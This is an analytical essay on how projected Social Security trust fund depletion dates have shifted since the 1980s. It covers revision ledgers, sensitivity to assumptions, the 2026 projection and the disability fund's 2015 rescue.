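Actual reserves kept pace with the 1983 projection throughout this period. The funds held $331 billion at the end of 1992, against a projected $245 billion, and $567 billion at the end of 1996, close to the projected $589 billion. Judged by reserves, the forecast was on track, even as the projected depletion date moved three decades earlier. The Trustees were revising their projections for the 2010s to 2050s, which could not yet be checked against actual results.

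A small revision could also move such a distant date a long way. The 1983 projection showed yearly deficits of only about 2 percent of taxable payroll in the 2040s and 2050s. A cumulative loss equal to 2 percent of one year's payroll would therefore move the date about a year earlier. Spread over the five or six decades before depletion, that loss would be tiny each year.

### Out to 2042

In 1998 the date began to move later, and in six reports it gained 13 years. The Economic Opportunity Institute's *Social Security Trustees Report 2001* (2001), an advocacy group's analysis, credited strong productivity and a thriving economy, and called fears of a crisis unfounded. The ledger supports the first claim, since economic data and assumptions added 0.59 points to the balance between 1998 and 2003, more than three times as much as any other factor.

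Some of that economic gain came from a change in how inflation was measured. In 1999, most of the improvement came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revisions to the consumer price index, which sets the yearly increase in benefits. When the index rises more slowly, so do benefits, while the wages that the program taxes are unaffected. Because the law ties benefits to the published index, whatever the true rise in living costs, the revisions improved the depletion date without anyone working or earning more.

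In 2000, changes of method (0.17 points) helped about as much as the economic assumptions (0.14 points). In 2001 the gain came mostly from new figures for the starting population. Economic assumptions helped again in 2002, but by 2003 the valuation period and demographic changes outweighed the remaining improvements. The date still moved out another three years in 2002 and one more in 2003.

The strong economy also added to the trust funds' reserves. The combined trust fund ratio rose from 154 percent at the start of 1997 to 263 percent at the start of 2002. Larger reserves delay depletion directly, which a more favorable assumption about the 2060s cannot do.

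### Seven steady reports, then a fall to 2033

From 2002 to 2008, the projected combined depletion date stayed between 2040 and 2042. That range is as narrow as the one since 2012, though it lasted half as long. Over the next four reports, the date moved to 2033. Anyone who had taken the steadiness of the earlier seven reports as a sign that the date was settled would have been wrong by at least seven years, more than three times the width of the range.

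The date stayed steady partly because some changes canceled out and others took effect too late to matter. In 2008 the actuaries revised how they project immigration. Changes in methods and program data improved the balance by 0.32 points that year, the largest gain of any kind in the 29 years, but the date stayed at 2041. Presumably most of the benefit would come after 2041, as larger numbers of immigrants and their children joined the workforce.

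The 2009 report was the first to take in the financial crisis. The Trustees lowered their near-term economic assumptions and also assumed faster declines in death rates at ages 65 to 84. The date moved four years, to 2037. It held there in 2010, when the Trustees added the expected effects of that year's health care laws, worth 0.14 points. (Much of this gain was from a planned tax on expensive employer health plans, which would have nudged employers toward paying taxable wages. Congress later repealed that tax, and the Trustees took 0.12 points back in the 2020 report.)

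The main change in 2011 was to projected death rates. New data and methods lowered them for people aged 65 and over, and near-term immigration and real earnings also came in lower, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2012 OASDI Trustees Report* (2012). Longer lives raise costs quickly, because people already drawing benefits draw them for longer, but the date moved only one year, to 2036.

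In 2012 the projected date moved three years earlier in a single year, as the Social Security Administration announced in *Projected Trust Fund Exhaustion Three Years Sooner Than Last Year* (2012). Stephen Goss, the chief actuary, told the National Academy of Social Insurance that the deficit had grown primarily because of updated economic data and assumptions. Chu and Burkhalter attribute 0.21 of the 0.44-percentage-point increase in the deficit to these updates.

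The effect on the date was stronger than those 0.21 points suggest, because the bad news fell in the near years. The 2012 report contains the yearly balances (income without interest, less cost) from both the old projection and the new one:

| Year | 2011 report | 2012 report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −0.36% | −0.93% | −0.57 |
| 2013 | −0.31% | −1.12% | −0.81 |
| 2015 | −0.30% | −1.01% | −0.71 |
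| 2018 | −0.59% | −0.93% | −0.34 |
| 2020 | −1.14% | −1.30% | −0.16 |
| 2025 | −2.52% | −2.70% | −0.18 |
| 2029 | −3.32% | −3.59% | −0.27 |

The yearly differences from 2012 to 2029 add up to 6.3 percent of one year's payroll, nearly three-quarters of it before 2021. The projected deficit for 2029 was 3.59 percent of payroll, so the lost money would have covered about a year and three-quarters of deficits at that level. Most of the rest of the three years comes from the interest the funds would have earned on that money and from the larger deficits after 2029.

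The business cycle explains the date's movements well in the late 1990s and from 2009 to 2012, but less well across the whole record. Drum (2019), writing in *Mother Jones*, used it to explain the whole record, saying that the 1991 recession moved the date earlier, the dot-com and housing booms moved it later, and the Great Recession moved it earlier again.

Drum's story works less well for other periods. Between the 1991 and 1994 reports the balance worsened by 1.05 points. Economic data and assumptions accounted for 0.29 of that, and disability and changes of method accounted for most of the rest. A recession pushes some workers to apply for disability benefits, so this split may understate the economy's role. During the housing boom the date did not improve, and the economic row of the ledger is slightly negative. Drum's story also leaves out revisions unrelated to growth, such as those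 to the ages of immigrants or the choice of an earnings sample.

### The 2003 projection against the outcome

The Social Security Trustees' *2003 Trustees Report* (2003) projected the latest depletion date of any report since 1991. That date cannot be checked yet, but enough time has passed to check the reserves projected for the middle years of the projection. In the intermediate scenario, the trust fund ratio would peak at 471 percent in 2016 and stand at 378 percent at the start of 2025. The projected ratio for 2025 was 173 percent in the high-cost scenario and 593 percent in the low-cost scenario.

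The funds began 2025 with reserves of $2,721.5 billion, or 169 percent of that year's cost of $1,609.5 billion. That ratio was less than half the intermediate projection of 378 percent and slightly below the high-cost projection. At 2025 costs, the intermediate projection would have meant reserves of about $6.1 trillion, roughly $3.4 trillion more than the funds held.

| Start of year | 2003 intermediate | 2003 high-cost | Outcome |
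|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 392% | 337% | about 360% |
| 2012 | 452% | 357% | about 340% |
| 2016 | 471% | 341% | about 305% |
| 2020 | 447% | 284% | about 260% |
| 2025 | 378% | 173% | 169% |
| 2026 | 362% | 147% | 151% |

The outcomes for 2008 to 2020 are estimates. The Social Security Administration publishes past ratios for OASI and DI separately, so the figures here are averages of the two, weighted by each fund's share of the program's cost.

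Chu and Burkhalter's ledger explains changes in the 75-year balance but does not break down the 2025 gap, so its causes have to be inferred from when the gap grew and by how much. The gap was about 30 points at the start of 2008, before the recession had done much damage. It reached about 110 points by 2012, more than half of its eventual size, and about 165 by 2016. Most of the gap therefore opened between 2008 and 2016, and it grew more slowly afterward.

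The recession and the weak recovery are the obvious cause. Fewer people worked, wages grew less than projected, and the payroll tax brought in less. The Congressional Research Service says of the 2000 report that no forecaster then could have allowed for the recession of 2007 to 2009, and the same is true of 2003. The 2012 revisions alone removed income or added cost between 2012 and 2024 equal to about 5.2 percent of one year's payroll. With a cost rate of a little over 15 percent, this lowers the trust fund ratio by roughly 34 points, before interest. The 2009 revisions would add to that.

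Low interest rates also added a lot to the shortfall, though they get less attention. In 2025 the funds earned $68.9 billion on about $2.6 trillion, or 2.6 percent. In 1997 the Trustees had assumed a long-run rate of 6.2 percent, and since 2003 they have cut the assumed long-run real rate in the 2006, 2016, 2019 and 2020 reports. Each lost percentage point on reserves of $2.7 trillion costs $27 billion a year, or about $400 billion over 15 years. If the funds earned two or three points less than expected for that long, lower interest accounts for roughly $1 trillion of the shortfall. The true loss is probably smaller, because part of the drop in interest rates reflected lower inflation, which also held down benefits.

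Lower death rates among older people raised costs in the 2009 and 2011 revisions. Two laws also contributed. A 2012 tax law reduced the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits. The Social Security Fairness Act, enacted in early 2025, raised benefits for some public employees, which increased the cost by which the 2025 reserves are divided. Both laws came after 2003, and the Trustees project only current law, so their effects are hardly forecasting errors.

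Falling birth rates contributed almost nothing to the gap, because children born after 2003 had paid little payroll tax by 2025. The change in valuation period accounted for about 70 percent of the net worsening in the 75-year balance between the 2003 and 2012 reports (0.53 of 0.75 points), but it did not contribute to the gap.

As with the 2027 and 2029 dates that Koitz compared, the match with the high-cost scenario does not show that the pessimistic assumptions were right. A severe shock followed by a more ordinary decade happened to produce the same ratio in 2025 as two decades of steadily unfavorable conditions. The actual funds fell below the high-cost path by about 2012, stayed below it through 2025, and began 2026 slightly above it. In the high-cost scenario, the reserves decline faster and faster and run out during 2031, while the Trustees now expect the actual funds to last until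 2034.

If the current estimate holds, the 2003 date of 2042 will have been eight years too late, on a forecast made 39 years ahead.

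## The steady date, 2012 to 2026

The 2012 report moved the combined date to 2033. The Social Security Trustees have published 14 reports since then, and the date has never moved by more than a year from one to the next. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service for reports through 2024 and from the Trustees for the last two. The balances come from Chu and Burkhalter.

| Report | Combined reserves run out | Years away | OASI reserves run out | Actuarial balance (% of taxable payroll) |
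|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2033 | 21 | 2035 | −2.67 |
| 2013 | 2033 | 20 | 2035 | −2.72 |
| 2014 | 2033 | 19 | 2034 | −2.88 |
| 2015 | 2034 | 19 | 2035 | −2.68 |
| 2016 | 2034 | 18 | 2035 | −2.66 |
| 2017 | 2034 | 17 | 2035 | −2.83 |
| 2018 | 2034 | 16 | 2034 | −2.84 |
| 2019 | 2035 | 16 | 2034 | −2.78 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 15 | 2034 | −3.21 |
| 2021 | 2034 | 13 | 2033 | −3.54 |
| 2022 | 2035 | 13 | 2034 | −3.42 |
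| 2023 | 2034 | 11 | 2033 | −3.61 |
| 2024 | 2035 | 11 | 2033 | −3.50 |
| 2025 | 2034 | 9 | 2033 | −3.82 |
| 2026 | 2034 | 8 | 2032 | −4.42 |

The combined depletion date changed in seven of the 14 reports after 2012, and from 2021 to 2025 it alternated between 2034 and 2035. Between 1994 and 2008, depletion stayed more than 30 years away because the projected date moved later almost as fast as time passed. Since 2012 the date has stayed nearly the same, so depletion is now 13 years closer.

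Over the same period the actuarial deficit grew by two-thirds. The Social Security Administration's press release announcing the latest report, *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026), described the combined projection in its headline as "Consistent with Prior Year". That was true of the depletion date, but the immediate payroll tax increase needed to keep the program solvent for 75 years rose from 3.65 to 4.25 percentage points in that year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

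### Where the larger deficit falls

Adding up Chu and Burkhalter's yearly figures for these reports gives another ledger:

| Cause of change in the balance | 2013–2019 | 2020–2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laws and regulations | −0.11 | −0.45 | −0.56 |
| Valuation period | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.81 |
| Demographic data and assumptions | −0.14 | −0.75 | −0.89 |
| Economic data and assumptions | −0.23 | +0.08 | −0.15 |
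| Disability data and assumptions | +0.14 | +0.27 | +0.41 |
| Methods and program data | +0.60 | −0.38 | +0.22 |
| Total | −0.11 | −1.64 | −1.75 |
| Combined date at start and end | 2033 → 2035 | 2035 → 2034 | 2033 → 2034 |

(Rounding keeps some columns from adding up exactly.)

The valuation period and the demographic changes account for 1.70 points, almost all of the worsening. The valuation period cannot affect the depletion date, and although the demographic changes can, most of their cost falls long after 2034.

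Births are the clearest case, because people who turn 20 in 2034 were born in 2014, and those who turn 62 that year, the earliest age for claiming a retirement benefit, were born in 1972. In *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026), a set of slides, the Social Security Administration's actuaries write that the lower assumption of 1.75 children per woman "has very little effect in the near term".

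The Social Security Trustees also vary one assumption at a time and keep the rest at their intermediate values. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights of the 2025 Trustees Report* (2025), from a professional association, gives the results for the 2025 report:

| Assumption | Range, favorable to unfavorable | 75-year deficit (% of payroll) | Combined reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 2.1 to 1.6 | 3.40 to 4.49 | 2034 throughout |
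| Yearly fall in death rates | 0.28% to 1.21% | 3.10 to 4.61 | 2034 throughout |
| Net immigrants per year | 1,696,000 to 833,000 | 3.40 to 4.28 | 2034 throughout |
| Real interest rate | 2.8% to 1.8% | 3.64 to 4.01 | 2034 throughout |
| Yearly growth in real wages | 1.73% to 0.53% | 2.64 to 5.03 | 2035 to 2033 |

Only wage growth changes the projected depletion year, by one year in either direction. Changes in death rates build up slowly, so a slightly faster yearly decline makes little difference over eight or nine years. Interest rates matter less than they once did because the fund is selling bonds and buying few new ones.

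The range in the immigration row describes average levels from 2035 onward, after the reserves are gone, so it doesn't show how a sudden drop in arrivals before then would affect the depletion date. Because immigrants are mostly of working age, such a drop reduces tax revenue right away, and the American Academy of Actuaries warned in the same paper that the 2025 drop could bring depletion closer.

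The table also suggests that the deficit could keep growing while the date stays the same. In *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, the economist Alicia Munnell (2026) doubts that the Trustees have lowered their birth rate assumption far enough. She notes that the current rate is about 1.59 children per woman and that the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.53 from 2035. Judging by the sensitivity figures, if the Trustees adopted 1.53, the 75-year deficit would grow by roughly half a point and the depletion date would hardly change.

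### How far a change can move the date

A change in the outlook affects the depletion date only through the money it adds or removes before then. For a gain or loss of about the same size every year, a rough rule is:

shift in years ≈ (lasting yearly change × years left) ÷ yearly shortfall at depletion

The numerator is the total gained or lost by the time the reserves run out, and the denominator is how much the program needs from its reserves each year at that point. The result is the number of years of shortfalls the money would have covered. The rule leaves out interest, which matters more over long periods.

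The rule can be tested against the 2025 tax law, whose effect on that year's projections the actuaries estimated in August 2025. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, they found that revenue would be about $16 billion a year lower and that depletion would come in the first quarter of 2034 instead of the third. The lost revenue adds up to $144 billion over nine years. Reserves were due to fall by $405 billion in 2033, so the rule gives a shift of a little over four months. The official dates are in quarters, so a four-month shift can easily appear as two quarters.

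The years left make a large difference. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service reported a depletion date of 2041, 33 years away. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calculates that yearly deficits will average 2.7 percent of payroll over the next decade. The same loss, 0.2 percent of payroll a year, has very different effects at these two distances:

| | 33 years left | 8 years left |
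|---|---|---|
| Loss each year | 0.2% of payroll | 0.2% of payroll |
| Total lost by depletion | 6.6% of one year's payroll | 1.6% of one year's payroll |
| Shift, if the yearly shortfall is 2.7% | 2.4 years | 0.6 years (about 7 months) |

The shortfall in 2041 would probably have been larger than 2.7 percent, which would reduce the shift in the middle column. At 3.3 percent, the deficit that the 2011 report showed for 2029, the shift would be two years. Interest on the lost money would increase the shift. With either adjustment, an error that would have moved the date by about two years in 2008 would now move it by months.

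Slower wage growth, by contrast, reduces income by a larger amount each year. If wages rise half a percentage point more slowly than expected each year, income is 0.5 percent lower in the first year, 1 percent lower in the second and 4 percent lower in the eighth. Based on the income in the 2026 report, the loss is about $7 billion in 2026, $80 billion in 2033 and $323 billion in total. With a 2034 shortfall of about $412 billion, that would move the depletion date earlier by a little over nine months. The Academy estimates a shift of roughly a year for a decade of wage growth that far below the assumptions.

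The size of the yearly shortfall also affects how much the depletion date moves. Under the low-cost assumptions the shortfall is only $48.5 billion in 2035, so a loss of $100 billion would use up about two years' worth of reserves, compared with about three months' worth under the intermediate assumptions. In the 2026 report, the low-cost combined date moved three years earlier, from 2051 to 2048, while the intermediate date stayed in the same quarter. A program running large deficits has a steadier depletion date than one that is nearly in balance, so some of the steadiness since 2012 is due to the program's poor finances.

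A severe shock could still move the date. The 2012 revision removed the equivalent of 6.3 percent of one year's payroll between 2012 and 2029, with about 4.5 points of it in the first eight years, and moved the date by three years. A revision of the same size in 2026, spread over the years in the same way, would have moved the combined date by about a year and two-thirds, from the middle of 2034 to late 2032.

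### Seven reports of mixed news

Several large, mostly unrelated events caused the annual changes since 2020. The causes below are those the Social Security Trustees give.

| Report | Main causes | Change in balance | Combined date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Repeal of the tax on expensive health plans; lower assumed births, inflation and interest rates | −0.43 | 2035, unchanged |
| 2021 | Pandemic; new data and methods for average benefits | −0.32 | 2034 |
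| 2022 | Fast recovery; fewer expected disability claims | +0.12 | 2035 |
| 2023 | Lower expected output; changes of method | −0.19 | 2034 |
| 2024 | Better economy and fewer expected disability claims, against lower assumed births | +0.11 | 2035 |
| 2025 | Repeal of two benefit offsets; slower recovery in births; smaller share of output going to workers | −0.33 | 2034 |
| 2026 | Lower assumed births and immigration; 2025 tax law; faster earnings growth | −0.60 | 2034, unchanged |

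The combined date moved by a year in both 2022 and 2024, when the balance changed the least, but did not move in 2020 or 2026, when the balance changed the most.

**The pandemic.** In 2021 the Trustees assumed that the pandemic had permanently lowered potential GDP, the value of what the economy can produce at full capacity, by about 1 percent. Employment and earnings then recovered much faster than the Trustees had expected, and in 2022 the combined date returned to 2035. The death toll had little effect on the long-range projections. The Trustees explain that from 2021 to 2025 the actuaries estimated long-run trends in death rates from data ending in 2019 and made temporary adjustments for the pandemic.

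Prices rose quickly in 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 the Trustees lowered their estimate of potential GDP again, by about 3 percent from 2026 onward. The date returned to 2034. Inflation raises benefits, but it usually raises taxable wages too, so the Academy expects it to have only a modest effect on the program's finances. It did serious damage in 1980 because prices outran wages and the retirement fund (OASI) had very little in reserve. According to the Social Security Administration, the fund held 219 percent of a year's cost at the start of 2023, compared with 23 percent at the end of 1979.

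The Social Security Fairness Act repealed two rules that reduced benefits for people with pensions from government jobs outside Social Security. The Windfall Elimination Provision reduced their own retirement benefits, and the Government Pension Offset reduced their spousal and survivor benefits. The repeal added 0.16 percentage points to the 75-year deficit and, unlike a change in assumed births, raised costs immediately.

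In the same report, the Trustees lowered the projected long-run share of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits from 62.8 to 61.2 percent. Together these changes moved the combined date from the second quarter of 2035 to the third quarter of 2034. OASI's date also moved three quarters earlier, from the fourth quarter of 2033 to the first, so the year stayed the same. In 2026 it moved only one quarter, but the year changed.

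The Trustees set the assumptions for their 2025 report in December 2024, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What the 2025 Trustees' Report Shows About Social Security* (2025). The depletion date projected in that report therefore did not reflect the sharp drop in immigration in 2025, the new tariffs or the tax law passed that July. The 2026 report was the first to account for all three.

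Lower immigration subtracted 0.21 points in 2026, partly because of a lower long-run level of temporary and unlawful immigration (1.20 million arrivals a year instead of 1.35 million) and partly because of fewer recent arrivals and more departures through 2030. Only the near-term changes affect the depletion date much. The tax law subtracted another 0.16 points, and the actuaries had already calculated that it alone would bring depletion forward to early 2034.

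### Why the 2026 date did not move

To show the effects of the 2026 changes in dollars, the table compares how much the combined reserves would fall each year in the two latest reports. The 2025 figures are the Academy's, and the 2026 figures are calculated from the year-end reserves given earlier.

| Year | Fall in reserves, 2025 report ($bn) | Fall in reserves, 2026 report ($bn) | Effect on reserves ($bn) |
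|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 181 | 160 (actual) | +21 |
| 2026 | 185 | 204 | −19 |
| 2027 | 215 | 256 | −41 |
| 2028 | 242 | 267 | −25 |
| 2029 | 270 | 287 | −17 |
| 2030 | 302 | 308 | −6 |
| 2031 | 336 | 328 | +8 |
| 2032 | 372 | 353 | +19 |
| 2033 | 405 | 377 | +28 |
| Total | 2,508 | 2,539 | −31 |

(Rounding keeps the last column from adding up exactly.)

The funds are projected to lose more through 2030 than the 2025 report showed, and less from 2031. By the end of 2033 the two projections differ by only $31 billion, less than one month's share of the 2034 shortfall. The combined depletion date moved slightly earlier but stayed in the same quarter.

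The later years improve because the Trustees now assume that average real earnings will rise by 1.72 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, up from 1.44 percent in the previous report. Using the same method as the wage calculation above, the extra 0.28 percentage points bring in about $180 billion by the end of 2033. The tax law takes away about $130 billion over those eight years. That leaves roughly $100 billion to be explained by lower immigration, corrections to past payroll tax payments and everything else.

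Without the faster earnings, the combined funds would have almost none of the projected $183 billion left at the end of 2033 and would run out around New Year's Day 2034. A slightly worse result on any other item would then have moved the reported depletion year to 2033.

Munnell thinks the case for this assumption is weak. The Trustees expect productivity, or output per hour worked, to grow by 1.62 percent a year through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office expects about 1.3 percent over nearly the same period. Munnell adds that, according to the official explanation of the economic assumptions, it is too early to know how artificial intelligence will affect productivity. Munnell also doubts the higher death rates in the 2026 report, which improve the 75-year balance by 0.09 points, and argues that the two changes hide the full effect of lower births and immigration.

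Productivity cannot explain most of the improvement. The Trustees raised assumed productivity growth by only 0.05 percentage points a year, less than a fifth of the increase in earnings growth. The rest must come from other sources, such as more hours of work or a larger share of output going to pay.

Past wage growth gives some reason for caution. According to the Academy, real wages have grown by less than 0.9 percent a year over the last 20 years, about half the rate the Trustees now assume for earnings, though the two measures may not be identical. However, the funds' income in 2025 was $21.9 billion higher than the Trustees had projected. Some of that gain may not last, because the Treasury first credits payroll taxes to the funds based on estimates, and the Trustees expect to correct those credits downward in 2026 and 2027.

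The higher death rates are better supported because they come from recent Medicare and population records. But the Trustees now project a life expectancy at birth of 81.8 years in 2056, lower than the Congressional Budget Office's 82.3 and the Census Bureau's 83.8. These differences affect the 75-year balance far more than they affect a depletion date eight years away.

Gains also offset losses before 2020. In 2013, lower death rates and a 2012 tax law lowered the balance by 0.32 points, and improved methods raised it by 0.35. Offsets like these can keep the date steady by chance, but they could also occur if forecasters took in bad news gradually. Checking for that requires statistical tests of successive revisions.

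### One date for two funds

The combined date includes the disability fund (DI), whose outlook changed more than any other part of the program's finances. In 2012 the Social Security Trustees projected that DI would run out in 2016 and OASI in 2035, which put the combined date at 2033, two years before OASI's. By 2026 they no longer projected that DI would run out within 75 years, mainly because applications had stayed low, and the combined date was 2034, two years after OASI's.

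| Report | Combined date compared with OASI's |
|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 2 years earlier |
| 2014–2017 | 1 year earlier |
| 2018 | same year |
| 2019–2023 | 1 year later |
| 2024 | 2 years later |
| 2025 | 1 year later |
| 2026 | 2 years later |

Over this period, OASI's depletion date moved three years earlier while the combined date moved one year later. If DI still made the combined date two years earlier than OASI's, the combined date would now be around 2030 or 2031. This is a crude estimate, but it suggests that the combined date stayed steady partly because two large changes, OASI's worsening and DI's improvement, happened to cancel.

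Under the 2025 projections in the Academy's table, OASI would be about $410 billion short by the end of 2033 if it kept paying full benefits, while DI would hold about $620 billion. Combining them would leave a positive balance of about $210 billion, but only if a law allowed DI to cover OASI's costs.

Most of OASI's decline since 2012 appears in the reports after 2020. According to the Social Security Trustees, the 2012 projection put its reserves at 321 percent of a year's cost at the start of 2018, and the actual figure was 330 percent. Reserves were higher than projected even though Congress had moved some of OASI's tax revenue to DI for 2016 to 2018. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities says this transfer did not change OASI's projected depletion year.

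The depletion date for OASI, the fund that pays retirees, has been fairly steady even on its own. It has stayed between 2032 and 2035 for 15 reports, after ranging from 2031 to 2055 in the reports from 1985 to 2011. Most of the stability does not come from combining the funds, but the combined date hides OASI's gradual move toward earlier depletion.

### Other forecasters and the published ranges

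The Congressional Budget Office, which makes its own projections, expected in June 2024 that the combined reserves would run out in 2034, a year earlier than the Trustees had projected that spring. By early 2026, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, the CBO expected OASI to run out in fiscal year 2032, which ends on September 30, and the combined funds in 2033. The Trustees' latest dates are the fourth quarter of 2032 for OASI and the third quarter of 2034 for the combined funds.

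The gap in expected productivity growth could account for the difference in the combined date. If earnings grew more slowly by the same 0.32 points a year, the funds would collect about $207 billion less by the end of 2033 and run out that December. This assumes pay follows productivity closely, so the match could be partly luck.

The Congressional Budget Office and the Trustees disagree much more about the size of the later shortfall than about the depletion date. The CBO expects benefit cuts to average 28 percent in the years after OASI runs out, while the Trustees project a 22 percent cut at depletion. Their dates are close because both start from the same reserves, tax rates and generation of retirees. Their agreement on the early 2030s is weak evidence that either has the right birth rate, because birth rates mostly affect the decades afterward.

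The Trustees' simulations also give a range for the combined date. In the 2025 report, the reserves ran out between 2033 and 2039 in 95 percent of the runs, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The Academy gives 2033 to 2037 for the middle 80 percent. In the 2026 report, the 95 percent range starts a year earlier, in 2032, and still ends in 2039, though the median date did not change.

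The range extends five years past the median but only two years before it. As with the low-cost and high-cost dates, much of the reason is that better-than-expected conditions shrink the yearly shortfall and worse ones enlarge it.

The range is still much narrower than the gap between 2032 and 2048 because, as the Social Security Trustees explain, gains in one variable often offset losses in another within a single simulation. The actual revisions since 2012 have offset one another in much the same way.

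Several factors can also worsen at once. From the 2008 report to the 2012 report, five of the six categories in Chu and Burkhalter's accounting worsened the balance, and the projected depletion date moved from 2041 to 2033. A recession lowers wages and employment, discourages some immigration and leads more people to apply for disability benefits. New disability applications rose from 1.5 million in 2007 to 1.9 million in 2010, according to the Social Security Administration. Some of the equations in the simulations link one variable to another, but the Trustees acknowledge that the results depend on how strong those links are. If the simulated links are too weak, the 95 percent range is too narrow, especially at the early end.

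## Two funds whose dates came close: Disability Insurance and Medicare's hospital fund

The combined funds are still eight years from their projected depletion date, so nobody can yet check that date against events. Two related funds have come closer to theirs. In late 2015 the Disability Insurance fund (DI) was about a year from running out. In 1997 Medicare's hospital fund was four years from its projected depletion date, and in 2021 it was five years away. Neither fund ran out, in some cases because Congress acted in time and in others because the forecasters had been too pessimistic.

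### The disability fund and the year 2016

DI nearly ran out of money in the 1990s. According to the Social Security Administration, the Trustees expected in 1992 that the fund would be depleted in 1997. In 1993 they moved the date to 1995. Congress raised DI's share of the payroll tax in October 1994. Goss (2014), in *The Foreseen Trend in the Cost of Disability Insurance Benefits*, told the Senate Finance Committee that the fund was eight months from depletion at that point. In 1995 the Trustees projected that the added revenue would keep the fund solvent until 2016.

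Twenty years later the projected depletion date was again 2016, though in 2011 it had been 2018, according to the Social Security Administration's *Projected Social Security Trust Fund Exhaustion a Year Sooner* (2011). The 1995 projection was accurate partly by luck. Goss notes that the Trustees had foreseen neither the strong growth of the following decade nor the 2008 recession, and that the two errors roughly canceled out.

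The slower forces were easier to predict. Baby boomers were reaching ages 45 to 64, when disability is most common, and more women had worked long enough to qualify. Between 1995 and 2014, the number of disabled workers and dependents drawing benefits rose from 5.9 million to 10.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Disability Insurance (DI) Trust Fund*. The fund's cost rose from 1.44 to 2.36 percent of taxable payroll, while its income stayed near 1.81 percent. Reserves fell from $215.8 billion at the end of 2008 to $60.2 billion at the end of 2014.

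ThinkAdvisor (2014), a trade publication for financial advisers, partly blamed a temporary payroll tax cut in 2011 and 2012. That cannot be right, because the Treasury reimbursed the funds for the lost revenue.

An easy remedy was to shift payroll tax revenue to Disability Insurance from the retirement fund (OASI), which held $2.7 trillion. Congress had passed eight laws since 1968 shifting the tax between the two funds, and President Obama proposed another shift. But the House had just adopted a rule that allowed one only if the same bill included other reforms, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget explained in testimony that year.

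The Bipartisan Budget Act, which Obama signed on November 2, 2015, raised DI's share of the payroll tax from 1.80 to 2.37 percent of taxable earnings for 2016 through 2018. It lowered OASI's share by the same 0.57 points, so the total rate did not change. The actuaries estimated that the law would move DI's depletion date from the fourth quarter of 2016 to the third quarter of 2022. OASI's depletion year stayed at 2035. The combined date stayed at 2034 because the two funds together received about the same money as before.

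The Disability Insurance fund lost $28.0 billion during 2015 and ended the year with $32.3 billion, according to the Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees' *A Summary of the 2016 Annual Reports* (2016). At that pace the money would have lasted about 14 more months, until early 2017.

Later figures show that the fund would not have recovered in time without help. In 2015 a 1.8 percent share of the tax brought DI $115.4 billion, so another 0.57 points were worth about $37 billion a year, or at least $110 billion over the three years. At the start of 2020 the fund held 62 percent of a year's cost, or around $90 billion if that cost was still close to the $146.6 billion of 2015. This was less than the transfer had brought in, so without the law DI would have run out before 2020, probably in 2017.

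### What the forecasters missed

The law explains why the date moved from 2016 to 2022, but not what happened next. The table gives the projected dates beside the Trustees' long-run assumption about new disability awards, which applies from the tenth year of each projection onward.

| Report | DI reserves run out | Assumed long-run awards per 1,000 eligible workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2018 | – |
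| 2012–2015 | 2016 | 5.4 |
| Estimate for the 2015 law | 2022 | 5.4 |
| 2016 | 2023 | 5.4 |
| 2017 | 2028 | 5.4 |
| 2018 | 2032 | 5.4 |
| 2019 | 2052 | 5.2 |
| 2020 | 2065 | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 2057 | 5.0 |
| 2022–2023 | none within 75 years | 4.8 |
| 2024 | none within 75 years | 4.5 |
| 2025–2026 | none within 75 years | 4.6 |

The dates for 2016 to 2019 come from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The Good News on Social Security*, and the 2021 date comes from ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Retirement Fund on Track to Go Bust in 2034* (2022). The assumed rates come from the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Disability Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). These rates cover workers who are insured and not already on benefits, and they are adjusted for age and sex.

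Applications had been falling since 2010. That year 2.94 million workers applied and 1.05 million won benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Disabled Worker Applications for Disability Benefits & Benefit Awards*. By 2019 applications were down to 2.02 million and awards to 724,000. Awards reached a low of 543,000 in 2022 and recovered to 666,000 in 2025. (These counts include applicants who turn out not to be insured, which is probably why they exceed the 1.9 million applications given earlier for 2010.)

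The Trustees had expected some decline as the economy recovered from the recession, but not a lasting one. In the 2012 report, a change to the long-run disability assumptions worsened the 75-year balance, so they evidently raised the assumed award rate two years after awards had peaked. They then kept it at 5.4 for seven reports. The actual rate, on the same adjusted basis, averaged 3.6 from 2016 through 2025.

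Others made similar assumptions. In 2015 a panel of outside experts endorsed 5.4, and in 2019 another panel recommended 4.9, only slightly below the 5.2 then in use. The Congressional Budget Office kept 5.2 until 2023. The Trustees describe their cuts as "incremental", and their current assumption is still about a quarter above the average of the last ten years. It is close to the average since 1995, 4.7, so they are assuming a partial return to earlier levels.

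In his 2014 testimony, Goss correctly told senators that the rapid growth in the disability rolls had reached its predicted end. He also expected the program's cost to settle at just under 0.8 percent of the country's output, but it kept falling relative to the wages taxed to fund it. Between 2015 and 2025, DI's yearly cost rose by 10 percent, while payroll tax revenue from the same 1.8 percent share rose by 66 percent. The 2025 figures imply a cost of about 1.5 percent of taxable payroll, close to the 1995 level.

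Researchers still disagree about why disability awards fell. Liu and Quinby (2023), in *Why Did Disability Insurance Rolls Drop from 2015 to 2019*, studied why the share of insured workers who won benefits each year fell from 0.69 percent in 2010 to 0.44 percent in 2019. They applied 2010 award rates at each age to the older population of later years and found that aging alone would have raised the share by 0.02 percentage points. They then used state records from 1990 to 2019 to estimate how applications respond to unemployment, and found that the recovery in jobs explained 0.14 points of the drop. Closures of local Social Security offices explained 0.01 points.

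Liu and Quinby attribute the remaining 0.13 points to stricter appeals, because in 2010 the agency began retraining its judges to approve fewer cases. They acknowledge that this figure is a remainder and would include the effect of any cause they left out. The Trustees' preferred explanations, which are less physically demanding work, wider access to health care, and employers more willing to accommodate a disability, could account for some or all of it.

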